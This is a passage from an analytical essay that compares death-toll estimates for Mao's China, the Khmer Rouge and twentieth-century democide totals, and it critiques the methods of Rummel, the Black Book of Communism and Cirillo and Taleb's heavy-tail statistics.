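Dikötter thinks officials and militias probably beat or tortured at least 2.5 million people to death nationwide (quoted in Econlib 2011). Ó Gráda finds the accounts of terror compelling but calls the total a weakly supported guess. There is no national register of these killings, and a total based on the worst reports will be too high if investigators mostly visited the worst places. The violence was certainly widespread, but the number of deaths is uncertain by a factor of several.

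### Land reform and the political campaigns

The party had been killing people it considered enemies since before it took power. During land reform, which ended in the early 1950s, its work teams sorted villagers into classes and organized meetings at which neighbours denounced their landlords. Crowds or improvised courts then killed many of the accused. No reliable national count exists, and estimates range from several hundred thousand to several million.

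From 1950 to 1953 the government also ran a campaign to suppress "counter-revolutionaries". Its targets included people with links to the defeated Nationalist government and members of secret societies, religious sects and criminal gangs. The authorities executed hundreds of thousands of them. As in Stalin's Terror, the leadership gave local officials guidance on how many people to kill, but in China it set the numbers as a share of the population.

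Many of those who escaped execution went to labour camps. Dikötter estimates that at least three million people died in them, but Ó Gráda calls this figure a guess too. For the years 1958 to 1962, Dikötter guessed the maximum number of prisoners and assumed that two-fifths of them died, which gave 700,000 deaths from hunger and disease. Conquest's similar calculation for the Soviet camps proved far too high, but China has not opened the records needed to check Dikötter's.

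### Counting the dead of the Cultural Revolution

In 1966 Mao called on students and workers to attack his opponents within the party, beginning the Cultural Revolution. The best-known violence was by the Red Guards, student groups who beat and humiliated teachers and officials. To find out what happened in the countryside, the sociologists Andrew Walder and Yang Su read more than a thousand county histories that local governments published after Mao's death. They recorded the deaths, injuries and persecution described in each one, with the dates and who was responsible.

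The main difficulty is that some county histories cover the period in detail and others barely mention it. Counting no deaths where a history reports none gives a minimum estimate. Assuming that those counties resembled the ones with detailed histories gives a much higher figure, which could be too high if the counties with the most killing also wrote the most about it. Censorship, however, could make the estimates too low. In a study of the Anti-Rightist Campaign based on the same kind of source, He and Wu note that editors often removed the numbers of victims of state violence.

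Walder later extended the work to cities, towns and more counties. He concluded that well over a million people had died, and that the authorities, not the Red Guards, had killed most of them. Soldiers, militias and new local governments did much of the killing from 1968 onwards, as they restored order and hunted for supposed conspirators. Deaths in fighting between armed factions are closer to war deaths than to democide, so not all of Walder's total belongs in the narrow count.

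### What Mao knew

On 25 March 1959 Mao told a meeting in Shanghai that when food was short it was better to "let half the people die" so that the rest could eat. The South China Morning Post's *A calamity made by man* calls this irrefutable proof that he condoned mass starvation. The historian Anthony Garnaut argues that Mao was speaking metaphorically about cutting the number of industrial projects so that the rest could be finished. If so, the remark is not evidence about the famine, and the case for intent has to be based on what Mao did.

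Bernstein thinks that Stalin's government deliberately took as much grain as it could during the Soviet famine, whereas Mao's took too much because it believed in harvests that did not exist. Ó Gráda adds that China had neither a secret police force able to see through the false reports nor the free press that Amartya Sen credits with preventing famines. Mao was reportedly shaken when he read about Xinyang in October 1960. His deputy, Liu Shaoqi, learned how bad the famine was only when he visited his home village in 1961.

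Fan and colleagues looked for signs of this ignorance in grain transfers. Provincial leaders were already selling more grain back to hungry villages in 1959, so they must have known about the famine. The central government did not reduce what it took from the worst-hit provinces until 1961, and Fan and colleagues infer that it did not know where people were starving. But a government that knew and did not care would have done the same, so the grain figures alone are not enough to establish ignorance.

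The evidence that Mao knew of the danger is stronger. He had compared his policy with Stalin's in early 1959, before most of the deaths, and he then punished the minister who criticized it. The leadership also knew that some people were going hungry when it decided in 1960 to repay the Soviet debt early, and Mao told the country to tighten its belt. This shows that he took a risk he had reason to understand and made it dangerous for anyone to tell him the result, but not that he wanted peasants to die. When the government did act in 1961, by importing grain and releasing its reserves, deaths fell quickly.

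### How much the total depends on the famine

Most of the famine deaths belong in the broad count, because nobody has shown that Mao meant people to starve. The exceptions are the people whom officials beat to death or deliberately deprived of food. The other totals are rough, since they depend on estimates that nobody can yet check against central records.

| Count | Deaths under Mao | What it includes |
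|---|---|---|
| Narrow | about 2 to 6 million | Land reform, executions, killings during the famine and the Cultural Revolution |
| Middle | about 3 to 10 million | The narrow count and deaths in camps and prisons |
| Broad | about 20 to 40 million | The middle count and the famine |

The low end of the narrow count uses cautious figures for deaths from land reform and from beatings during the famine, and the high end uses Dikötter's figure of 2.5 million for the beatings. The broad count uses the demographers' range for the famine. Its most likely value is around 35 million, which allows for famine estimates already including some of the people who died in camps or from beatings.

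Whether famine deaths count as democide therefore matters far more for Mao's total than for Stalin's or Hitler's. Including them roughly doubles Stalin's total and multiplies Mao's by at least four. Rummel first excluded the Chinese famine from democide and later included it, which raised his world total by tens of millions.

Caplan's figure of 65 million for Maoist China includes 30 million famine deaths, which is close to the best estimates. But the remaining 35 million would have to come from executions, camps and political campaigns, and that is more than three times the highest figure in the middle count.

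## Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from 17 April 1975 until a Vietnamese invasion overthrew them on 7 January 1979. They caused roughly 1.9 million excess deaths in a country of about eight million people. About one Cambodian in five died as a result of their rule, whereas Mao's famine killed about fifteen times as many people but only one Chinese person in twenty. Probably around half of the Khmer Rouge's victims died by violence, and the rest from hunger, exhaustion and disease.

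### Emptying the cities

Cambodia had been at war since 1970, and about two million refugees had crowded into the capital, Phnom Penh. The Khmer Rouge took the city in April 1975 and immediately ordered everybody out. The demographer Heuveline (2001), in *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, notes that food was running short but thinks the motive for the evacuation was probably political. The Khmer Rouge emptied the other cities in the same way.

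The regime marched the city-dwellers into the countryside and put them to work on the land. It called them "new people", as opposed to the "base people" who already lived there. Long days of labour, small rations and malaria killed many of them, especially the sick, the old and the very young.

By 1976 food was short for all civilians, including base people. The government fed its troops first and exported some of the harvest to pay for weapons. Productive adults received more food than children. Clinics had lost their trained staff and medicines, so people died of treatable illnesses.

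People who tried to feed themselves risked execution. Craig Etcheson, who reported on a survey of the country's mass graves, cites villagers who saw the Khmer Rouge kill people for keeping a fish, crab or snail they had caught. The officials responsible knew that people were hungry, so many of the hunger deaths count as democide under Rummel's test of reckless disregard for life, even if nobody planned them.

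### Executions and purges

The Khmer Rouge killed soldiers, policemen and civil servants of the government they had defeated, often along with their relatives. They also killed former students, whom they called intellectuals, and "capitalists", a class that could include a noodle seller or a motorcycle taxi driver. Small offences could be fatal too. Witnesses told Etcheson's colleagues that cadres in one province killed farmers on the spot for walking on the wrong side of the plough.

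Researchers have found 196 Khmer Rouge prisons, and much of the killing took place at or near them. At S-21, the secret police headquarters in Phnom Penh, interrogators tortured prisoners to obtain confessions. Guards at some provincial prisons shackled people and left them without food until they died. Those deaths belong in the narrow count because starvation was the method of execution.

The purges then spread to the party. When the leadership condemned a regional official, the police also arrested those who had served under that official. In 1978 they also arrested ordinary residents of the Eastern Zone, on the Vietnamese border, and sent large numbers of them to Kampong Chhnang province to be killed. Kampong Chhnang had about 4 per cent of Cambodia's population but more than 20 per cent of the bodies in Etcheson's grave estimates. That share may also be high because, according to some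 accounts, guards there routinely killed forced labourers who had become too weak to go on building a military airfield.

### The Cham and the Vietnamese

The regime treated the Cham, a Muslim minority, especially harshly. *Treatment of the Cham* contains allegations by the investigating judges of the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a tribunal that Cambodia set up with the United Nations. The judges say that the Khmer Rouge banned Islam, burned Qurans, scattered Cham villagers among Khmer ones, and killed whole Cham communities in 1977 and 1978. At one village, a cadre ordered prisoners to line up as Cham, Khmer or mixed, and a young Cham woman saved herself by claiming to be Khmer.

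*The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia* (Kiernan 2003) estimates that 90,000 of 250,000 Cham died, or 36 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent of the Khmer majority. The tribunal's demographic experts gave the same two percentages, so they may well have taken them from Kiernan. Ysa Osman estimated that 500,000 or more of 700,000 Cham died. Kiernan rejects this estimate because the Cham were around 3 per cent of the population in official counts going back to 1874, and 700,000 would have been nearly 10 per cent.

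About 300,000 members of the Vietnamese minority fled or were driven out in 1970, and the Khmer Rouge expelled another 150,000 in 1975. Kiernan thinks that about 20,000 remained and that all of them died.

In 2018 the tribunal convicted two surviving leaders, Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan, of genocide against the Vietnamese, and Nuon Chea alone of genocide against the Cham (*Trial Chamber Case 002/02 Against Nuon Chea and Khieu Samphan* (2020)). An appeal court upheld Khieu Samphan's genocide conviction in 2022 (Ciorciari, *Case 002/02 Against Khieu Samphan* (2023)). By Kiernan's figures, these two minorities account for only about one death in fifteen. Most of the victims were Khmer, like their rulers, and the regime killed them for their class, politics or disobedience, grounds that the 1948 Genocide Convention does not cover.

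### Kiernan's interviews

In the early 1980s Kiernan used about 500 interviews with survivors to estimate the share of each group that had died, then multiplied each share by the group's size. The table condenses his figures, which Sharp reproduces in *Counting Hell*.

| Group | Population in 1975 | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer "new people" | 2,600,000 | 650,000 | 25% |
| Khmer "base people" | 4,500,000 | 675,000 | 15% |
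| Chinese | 430,000 | 215,000 | 50% |
| Cham | 250,000 | 90,000 | 36% |
| Vietnamese | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100% |
| Other minorities | 90,000 | 21,000 | 23% |
| Total | 7,890,000 | 1,671,000 | 21% |

Sharp points out that estimates from interviews tend to be too low when deaths cluster in certain families. Suppose one family of ten loses eight members and another loses two. Half of the twenty people have died, but eight of the ten survivors belong to the second family and report a death rate of 20 per cent, while the other two report 80 per cent. The average answer is 32 per cent. Deaths in Cambodia did cluster in families, because the Khmer Rouge often killed a suspect's relatives too.

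Kiernan also checked his total against population figures. He calculated that Cambodia would have had 8.21 million people in January 1979 without the excess deaths, but a later count implied only 6.36 million. The gap of 1.85 million is slightly higher than his interview estimate, and he concluded that between 1.67 and 1.87 million people had died. This range spans several separate estimates, so it does not measure the possible error in any of them.

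Other totals differ much more. The historian Michael Vickery calculated 740,800 excess deaths, fewer than the 800,000 that Pol Pot acknowledged, according to Country Studies' *Revolutionary Terror*. Vickery assumed that 7.1 million people were left in Cambodia when the Khmer Rouge took power, but the regime's figure for March 1976, after nearly a year of deaths, was 7.7 million. The government that Vietnam installed counted 3.3 million deaths in a house-to-house survey. It counted some victims more than once when several relatives reported them, and added bodies from graves without checking whether families had already reported them.

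### Heuveline's simulation

Cambodia held no census between 1962 and 1998, so demographers have to estimate births, migration and ordinary deaths over a long gap. Most have chosen one value for each and reported one total. Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, instead let 47 uncertain quantities vary together:

1. He gave each quantity a range of plausible values and decided how likely each value was. For example, he assumed that the 1962 census had missed about 3.2 per cent of the population, give or take a percentage point.
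2. A computer picked random values for the 18 quantities that affect the years up to April 1975, and projected the 1962 population forward to that date by age and sex. It did this 100 times.
3. It picked values for another 24 quantities and worked backwards from the 1998 census to January 1979, also 100 times.
4. It paired every 1975 population with every 1979 population, making 10,000 pairs. For each pair it picked five more values, covering births, emigration and the timing of deaths under the Khmer Rouge, and calculated the excess deaths.

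Round numbers near the middle of his ranges illustrate one of these calculations. It starts with 8.1 million people, adds 950,000 births, and subtracts 350,000 emigrants and 450,000 normal deaths. That leaves 8.25 million people who should have been alive in January 1979. If the backward projection gives 6.35 million, the missing 1.9 million are excess deaths.

The median of the 10,000 results was 1.90 million, and 95 per cent were between 1.20 and 2.76 million. About one result in 200 was below one million, and about one in 200 was above three million. The usual range of "one to two million" covers 60 per cent of the results, while the narrower range of 1.5 to 2.25 million covers 69 per cent.

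These percentages depend on the ranges Heuveline chose, and he admits the choice is partly subjective. He also treated the quantities as independent, although he expects any links between them to make little difference.

The tribunal's own demographic report gave a narrower range, 1.75 to 2.2 million deaths (O'Toole (2010), *KRT releases demographic survey results*). The report's experts compared figures from 12 existing sources, including Heuveline's earlier work, so their range is not a separate measurement (The Cambodia Daily, *Expert Has New Numbers on Deaths Under KR*). Heuveline's range is a better guide to how uncertain the toll is, because the experts' range shows only where they thought the best estimates lay.

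### The civil war and the hunger of 1979

Two disasters, one before Khmer Rouge rule and one after, make the regime's death toll harder to isolate. From 1970 to 1975 Lon Nol's government fought the Khmer Rouge and their allies, and the United States bombed eastern Cambodia. Lon Nol's army also killed thousands of Vietnamese civilians, which was democide by a different government. A widely repeated figure of 700,000 war deaths has no known basis. Demographers have estimated about 300,000 or fewer, and Kiernan argued that the bombing killed no more than 150,000.

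The hunger of 1979 followed the Vietnamese invasion. Many Cambodians left the fields to go home or look for their families, crops went untended, and there was a drought. The Khmer Rouge share the blame, since they had left the population exhausted and without food stocks. Estimates of the death toll go as high as 500,000, though critics consider that far too high.

Estimates of the Khmer Rouge toll depend on how many people died in the war before April 1975 and in the famine after January 1979. A higher figure for either lowers the toll, because it means that fewer people were alive when the period began or that more survived it. In 2001 Heuveline thought 300,000 a reasonable estimate for each disaster, but the ranges in his simulation stop at 250,000 for the war and about 280,000 for the famine, with an average of 150,000 for each. Setting both at 300,000 would lower his central estimate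 to about 1.6 million, close to Kiernan's.

### Counting bodies in mass graves

From 1995 to 2007 the Documentation Center of Cambodia (DC-Cam), a research institute in Phnom Penh, mapped the country's mass graves. DC-Cam's *Mapping the Killing Fields* lists 19,733 burial pits. By the end of 1999 DC-Cam had estimated that the graves it had found held 1,112,829 victims. Sharp cites a later figure of 1,386,734.

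These numbers are less exact than they look. The teams usually located a ruined prison, found former prisoners or guards, and asked them where the bodies were. Some of the body counts come from people who had dug up the graves, or from counts of skulls in nearby memorials. Others are investigators' estimates for pits that nobody had excavated.

Etcheson suggested that the graves might support an estimate of three million deaths. Interview studies had attributed as few as 31 per cent of deaths to execution, so more than a million executions could imply over three million deaths in all. Kiernan called this baseless, because nobody had counted all the bodies or established that every victim had been executed. Some graves might hold people who died of hunger or disease.

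The population figures make a total of three million deaths very unlikely, even if the graves do hold 1.1 million murdered people. If 1.9 million people died, 1.1 million executions would mean that killings made up 58 per cent of the deaths and that the interview studies had put the share too low.

### How many died by violence

Heuveline's central estimate is 1.09 million violent deaths, or 57 per cent of the total, with a 95 per cent range of 728,000 to 1.46 million. He used age and sex to separate these from the other deaths. Disease and hunger mostly kill small children and old people, while executions and combat kill more adults, especially men. He raised the rate of natural deaths in his model until it accounted for every excess death in one age group of women, and classed the deaths still unaccounted for in the other groups as violent. Males made up more than 80 per cent of these violent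 deaths.

Interviews give a lower share of violent deaths. The demographer Marek Sliwinski's respondents attributed 36 per cent of excess deaths to violence, but another 13 per cent of their lost relatives had disappeared or died of unknown causes. Depending on how many of them were killed, the violent share rises to between 39 and 45 per cent. The tribunal's experts estimated 800,000 to 1.3 million violent deaths. An early estimate of no more than 120,000 is hard to believe, since the lowest of Heuveline's 10,000 results was 377,000.

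Heuveline's method could overcount or undercount violent deaths. Because the regime gave children less food, more of them may have starved than his model predicts, and he would have counted the extra deaths as violent. But he assigned as many deaths as he could to natural causes, so he may have missed many murdered women. His lowest estimate for them is 11,000. His count of violent deaths also includes soldiers killed fighting Vietnam, who are not victims of democide.

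A narrow count of about one million is therefore reasonable, and the broad count is about 1.9 million. The middle count is unusually hard to define because the regime had deported the entire urban population and controlled where everyone else lived, worked and ate. It is roughly 1.5 million if it includes the non-violent deaths of "new people." Rummel estimated 2,035,000 victims, which is much closer to the modern evidence than his Soviet and Nazi totals are.

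### Why the share was so high

China had about eighty times as many people as Cambodia, so Mao's government could cause far more deaths while being much less dangerous to the average citizen. If the Chinese had died at the Cambodian rate of 21 per cent, the toll would have been over 130 million. Stalin's nine million victims were about 6 per cent of a Soviet population of some 160 million.

Cambodia's death rate was probably so high partly because Cambodians had so few safe places. Stalin and Mao took grain from peasants partly to feed the cities, which suffered much less from famine. The Khmer Rouge emptied the cities and made nearly all civilians depend on rations from the same collective system. In Kiernan's table, even the Khmer "base people", whom the regime favoured, had a death rate of 15 per cent, about three times that of China's population in Mao's famine.

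Kiernan found that Indonesia's invasion and occupation of East Timor, which began in 1975, killed more than a fifth of the population, as Khmer Rouge rule did in Cambodia. But East Timor was a conquered territory with fewer than 700,000 inhabitants, whereas the Khmer Rouge killed people in their own country.

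## World totals compared with wars and pandemics

The governments of Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot deliberately killed about 15 to 19 million people between them. Adding deaths in custody and from famine brings the total to about 58 million. The table gives each count in millions.

| Regime | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union under Stalin | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Nazi Germany | 11 | 12 | 12 |
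| China under Mao | 2–6 | 3–10 | 35 |
| Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| All four | 15–19 | 20–28 | 58 |

Hitler's government killed the most people on purpose, while Mao's caused the most deaths overall. Mao's famine makes up about half of the broad total of 58 million, which could be anywhere from 43 to 63 million because the famine's death toll is uncertain. The narrow total would rise by about three million if Stalin meant the famine in Ukraine to kill people. Nazi Germany has the same middle and broad counts because most of the people it starved are already in the narrow count.

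The broad counts for the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China come to 56 million, well short of 100 million. Caplan's total for those three states alone is 110 million. Including other totalitarian states would raise the broad count, but they would have to add over 40 million deaths to make "over 100 million" correct. Most published world totals are higher still.

### From 169 million to 262 million

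The best-known world total is Rummel's. In *Death by Government*, he estimated that governments murdered 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, and he later gave 174 million for the whole century. He then raised the total to 262 million on his website, *20th Century Democide*. He added 38 million deaths from Mao's famine, none of which he had originally counted as democide, and 50 million deaths under colonial rule, for which his earlier estimate was 870,000.

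A third of the final total therefore comes from two late decisions. Rummel changed the figure for China because, according to Harff, a political scientist who studies genocide, he had concluded that the famine was an intentional result of government policy. His 38 million is also several million higher than the best-supported estimate of how many people starved. The colonial figure is even harder to check, because colonial governments in Africa and Asia kept few or no records of births and deaths.

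Adding the famine also doubled Mao's figure and put him well ahead of Stalin, who had been first on Rummel's earlier list. *The 20th century's Bloodiest "Megamurderers" according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) reproduces that list. Its five highest totals were over 42 million deaths for Stalin, nearly 38 million for Mao, nearly 21 million for Hitler, over 10 million for the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, and over four million for Lenin.

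### How Rummel combined estimates

Rummel collected thousands of estimates from other people's books and articles and combined them, rather than working in archives himself. His *Statistics Of Yugoslavia's Democide* sets out the procedure for one country. Nazis, Croatian fascists, Serbian royalists (the Chetniks) and Tito's communist Partisans all killed civilians there during the Second World War, and Tito's government continued killing afterwards.

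1. He gathered every estimate he could find, including claims by people with an obvious interest in a high or low number.
2. He sorted them into categories, such as "collaborators" killed in 1945 or Croats killed by Tito's forces, and gave each category a low, a middle and a high figure.
3. He added the categories together, subtracting something for victims who appeared in more than one. For the Croats, he assumed that three-quarters of the low figure, half of the middle one and a quarter of the high one overlapped with deaths he had already counted.
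4. He compared the result with figures for the country's total war deaths and population.

Where he had almost no estimates, he made his own. For Tito's prisons and labour camps, he took rough inmate numbers and assumed that 1 to 5 per cent died each year until 1955 and that half that share died each year for the next ten years. This gave him a range of 17,000 to 206,000 deaths.

Rummel expected the truth to lie somewhere between the sum of the low figures and the sum of the high ones, and chose a middle value he considered prudent. He admitted that his totals were approximate. Anyone can follow his procedure line by line and change an assumption they dislike.

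Its weakness is that a bad source can affect the result even when Rummel doubted it. Omrčanin, a writer who had worked for the wartime Croatian state, claimed that the Chetniks killed 500,000 Croats. Rummel found no justification for the number and no other estimate close to it, but he thought it possible, so he used it as his high figure. He then set his middle figure at a fifth of it, or 100,000.

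Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, objects that the estimates Rummel used for Tito's government are largely hearsay and unscholarly claims by highly biased authors. Dulić also disputes Rummel's assumption that overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel out. That assumption is doubtful because an estimate can't go below zero but can be many times too high. If a government killed 100,000 people, and its defenders claim zero deaths while its enemies claim a million, the midpoint is 500,000, five times the true number.

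### Testing the method on Yugoslavia

Rummel estimated that all sides together murdered between 1.23 and 3.43 million people in Yugoslavia during World War II. *Estimating the Total Demographic Loss of World War II in Yugoslavia* (Ćosić and Anušić, 2020) reviews nine attempts to measure the country's losses. The two most detailed, by Bogoljub Kočović and Vladimir Žerjavić, put deaths from all causes, including soldiers killed in battle, at 1,014,000 and 1,027,000. Both totals are lower than Rummel's minimum for murders alone.

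Neither estimate is final. Kočović and Žerjavić used the same sources and similar methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, and Ćosić and Anušić think Žerjavić made a methodological error. Earlier estimates went as high as 1.8 million deaths. If that figure were right, Rummel's minimum would be possible, but his maximum would still be almost twice the total number of deaths.

Rummel checked his work against a total of about 1.7 million war deaths and noticed that his middle and high figures were far too large to fit. He kept them, reasoning that the total might have missed some kinds of killing. Ćosić and Anušić trace the 1.7 million to a speech Tito gave in May 1945, before anyone had collected the data. Two years later, the government gave a mathematics undergraduate two weeks to calculate Yugoslavia's losses before a peace conference, and he also reached 1.7 million.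 His figure was for total demographic loss, which includes lost births and emigrants, but other people later treated it as a number of deaths.

Rummel's other check had the same problem. He took it as support that his total was smaller than the shortfall in Yugoslavia's population by 1965, but the shortfall also included people who were never born. Even so, Dulić finds that Rummel's middle estimates for Tito's killings contradict his own population data.

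Tito accounts for only about a million of Rummel's 169 million, so correcting this case would barely change the world total. The case matters more if the same method also went wrong elsewhere. Rummel replied that it had no wider implications. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) answered that it might, because he was criticizing the method, and that Rummel had avoided the main point, the quality of his sources. Dulić left open whether better sources would change the overall results much.

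### The Soviet figure and Harff's defence

Better sources greatly reduce the estimate for the Soviet Union. Rummel's figure of 42 million deaths under Stalin is almost five times the broad count of nine million. That figure and his 62 million for the whole Soviet period both depend on guesses about the camps made before the archives opened. Most of those guesses shared an error, so combining them could not correct it. When Rummel later revised his world total, he raised the numbers for China and the colonies but announced no change to the Soviet one.

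In a 1996 review, Harff complained that Rummel almost always chose numbers "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses". Two decades later she defended him, noting that he had taken care to report several estimates for each event and usually worked with averages or medians. By then she had also become more critical of the country specialists who attack global datasets. Someone comparing 190 countries has to rely on whatever research exists, and for some massacres there is hardly any. Few killers count their victims accurately. Harff also points out that democide is a very broad category, so its totals are bound to be higher than those for genocide.

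This is a reasonable defence of Rummel's main conclusion, that dictatorships kill far more people than democracies, which would hold even if all his figures were halved. It does little to defend the totals. In the argument about oversight and tyranny, a toll that is double the true figure makes preventing tyranny look twice as valuable as it is.

Harff also thinks researchers must assume high death rates at first, because perpetrators hide what they do. That makes sense as a warning against official figures, but Harff's own experience suggests that researchers should be ready to lower their estimates later. Harff first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million deaths for Cambodia, then lowered them after reading a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. Heuveline's later work suggests that this correction went too far.

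Replacing Rummel's figures for the four dictators with the broad counts would lower his world total from 262 million to about 180 million. That would not be a better estimate of world democide, because it would still include about 120 million deaths attributed to other governments, including the 50 million in the colonies. Historians have examined few of those deaths as closely as they have examined the deaths of Stalin's victims.

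### The Black Book of Communism

The other famous total covers only communist governments. *The Black Book of Communism*, a collection of studies by several historians, appeared in France in 1997. Its editor, Stéphane Courtois, wrote in the introduction that communism had killed nearly 100 million people. His figures add up to about 94 million, including 65 million in China, 20 million in the Soviet Union, and two million each in Cambodia and North Korea.

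Two of the main contributors to *The Black Book of Communism* publicly accused its editor, Stéphane Courtois, of being obsessed with reaching a total of 100 million deaths. Nicolas Werth, who wrote the Soviet chapters, put the Soviet toll at about 15 million. Jean-Louis Margolin, who wrote about China and Cambodia, rejected Courtois's figure of one million deaths in Vietnam. Both also objected that the introduction equated communism with Nazism.

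Their dissent damages the total's credibility more than it reduces the total. Lowering the Soviet figure to 15 million would still leave almost 90 million, because the Chinese figure makes up more than two-thirds of the total. The larger problem is that the Chinese figure, 65 million, is nearly twice the broad count for Mao. Caplan uses the same figures as Courtois for China and the Soviet Union, so his total has the same problem. The next table compares the estimates in millions.

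| Country or ruler | Broad count | *Black Book* | Rummel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 9 (Stalin only) | 20 | 42 (Stalin only) |
| China under Mao | 35 | 65 | 76 |
| Nazi Germany | 12 | not covered | 21 |
| Khmer Rouge | 1.9 | 2 | 2 |

The Soviet figure in the *Black Book* also includes the civil war and the famine of 1921–22, which explains part of the gap. The estimates agree best for Cambodia, because its population was small enough to rule out the most extreme claims and several researchers interviewed survivors within a few years.

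### The worst atrocities since 1800

A more recent dataset covers wars as well as massacres. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. Together they killed 266 million, of whom 181 million, or 68 per cent, died in the ten worst.

The essay attributes 153 million deaths, or 60 per cent of the total, to totalitarian regimes. This figure is not comparable with the 58 million for the four regimes, because it includes deaths in wars that totalitarian states fought. It also excludes Mao's famine, which the essay treats as an accident of terrible policy, but includes the famine in Ukraine on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse. Famines in British India that killed 25 to 30 million people are excluded for the same reason as Mao's. The tolls for several nineteenth-century events,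 such as the Taiping Rebellion in China, do include deaths from hunger and disease, because the surviving records seldom separate them from violent deaths.

About 13 million of the 266 million deaths also seem to be missing from the essay's breakdown by regime. If 153 million deaths are 60 per cent of the total, the total is about 255 million, and the other categories imply roughly the same. The discrepancy makes little difference to the percentages.

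The concentration of deaths in a few events is more important. The average event in the dataset killed 2.3 million people. Without the ten worst, the average falls to 800,000. Estimates of how many people a "typical" atrocity kills therefore depend mostly on whether the sample includes a handful of extreme cases.

### Why the average is misleading

Deaths in wars have a heavy tail, which means that very large death tolls are rare but not rare enough to ignore. A single war can kill more people than hundreds of others combined, so adding one to a large sample can change the mean a lot. This doesn't happen with human height, because nobody is ten times as tall as the average.

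*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts of the last two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. It also includes some killings by dictatorships, such as Stalin's and Mao's. In its data, an event with at least a million deaths began every 34 years on average, and one with at least ten million every 133 years. The second threshold is ten times as high as the first, but events that reached it were only about four times as rare.

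Above a certain size, the chance that an event kills more than *x* people falls roughly in proportion to

*x*^(−*α*).

A smaller *α* means a heavier tail. Cirillo and Taleb's estimates imply that *α* is about two-thirds. An event eight times as large is therefore only four times as rare, because 8 to the power of two-thirds is 4. If sixteen events each kill over a million people, about four of them will kill over eight million and about one will kill over 64 million. At each step the number of events falls by three-quarters but the deaths per event rise eightfold, so the biggest events contribute most of the deaths.

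When *α* is below one, the formula gives an infinite average. That is impossible, since a war cannot kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this in three steps. They first converted each death toll to the equivalent share of the 2015 world population, 7.2 billion. They then stretched the scale with the function

*φ*(*Y*) = *L* − *H* log((*H* − *Y*) / (*H* − *L*)),

where *Y* is the death toll, *L* is the smallest toll they considered and *H* is the world population. For ordinary wars this changes almost nothing. As *Y* approaches the whole population, *φ*(*Y*) grows without limit, which allowed them to use the standard mathematics for heavy tails. Finally, they converted the result back to real deaths and calculated the average.

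For events that would kill at least 145,000 people in today's world, the average recorded toll was 17.7 million. The average implied by their model, the "shadow mean", was 36.9 million, about twice as high. The recorded average is too low because a limited stretch of history will probably not contain the rarest disasters, just as fifty years of flood records will probably not include the worst flood in a thousand years. Taleb makes the same point in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), writing that the observed mean "is not an estimator of true mean".

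The factor of two is rough. Much of the difference comes from hypothetical events larger than any in the data, and nobody has observed how often those happen. The shadow mean was between 1.85 and 2.9 times the recorded one, depending on the minimum size of event that Cirillo and Taleb counted. Some of the old death tolls are also doubtful. Historians inferred a huge loss of life in China's An Lushan rebellion of 755 partly from a drop in the tax census, but a rebellion also leaves fewer officials to count taxpayers. Cirillo and Taleb found that the tail stayed heavy when they picked different estimates for each war or randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger ones. It became much lighter only when most of the events removed were very large ones, such as the world wars.

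These results apply mainly to wars, and there have been too few murderous dictatorships to fit such a curve to them alone. But the deaths under those dictatorships are just as concentrated. Mao's regime accounts for 60 per cent of the broad count for the four regimes, so the average of about 14 million each is a poor guide to any of them except perhaps Hitler's.

Heavy tails also make quiet periods hard to interpret. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, events with at least five million deaths began at very irregular intervals, averaging 93 years. Seventy years without one is therefore weak evidence that the world has become more peaceful. For the same reason, the decades since the Khmer Rouge fell are weak evidence that democide has become less likely.

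### Both world wars

Cirillo and Taleb give a range of 14.7 to 18.4 million deaths for the First World War, with a middle estimate of 15.4 million. For the Second World War they give 48 to 85 million, with a middle estimate of 73 million. The first war killed about 0.9 per cent of the people then alive, and the second about 3.2 per cent.

The broad count is the fairest comparison with these figures, because totals for the Second World War include many people who died of hunger and disease. The war killed more people than all four regimes combined by the middle estimate of its death toll, but fewer by the lowest.

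Adding the two totals would count most of Hitler's victims twice. Subtracting his 12 million from the 73 million leaves 61 million other deaths in the war. Together, the war and the four regimes caused about 119 million deaths. The true figure may be up to a million lower, because Soviet war losses also include people who died in Stalin's camps and places of exile during the war. Outside the Second World War, the broad count for the regimes is about 46 million deaths, nearly all under Stalin and Mao.

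Rummel claimed that governments had murdered six times as many people as died in combat in all the century's wars. His total of 262 million murders implies about 44 million combat deaths. He defined murder very broadly but counted war deaths so narrowly that he left out civilians who died of hunger or disease because of the fighting. The two world wars alone killed about 88 million people, according to Cirillo and Taleb's middle estimates.

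Even one of these regimes, however, was far deadlier than most wars. Only about twenty events in the two thousand years that Cirillo and Taleb studied killed five million people or more, and Stalin, Hitler and Mao each killed more than that. Wars today are much smaller. BTI Blog's *The Erosion of Democracy* cites an estimate by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group, that armed conflicts killed 245,000 people in 2025, five times as many as in 2010. At that rate, armed conflicts would take more than two centuries to kill 58 million people.

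A few earlier disasters killed on the same scale as the twentieth-century regimes, when the world had far fewer people. *Countdown*, a ranking based on Matthew White's book *Atrocities*, gives 25 million deaths for the fall of China's Ming dynasty in the seventeenth century, and 20 million each for the Taiping Rebellion and Stalin. The Stalin figure is about half of Rummel's and twice the broad count. If the Ming figure is right, the wars that ended the dynasty killed perhaps one person in twenty worldwide, a larger share than the Second World War did. The evidence for such old totals is much poorer than for twentieth-century ones.

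### Influenza, AIDS, COVID-19 and plague

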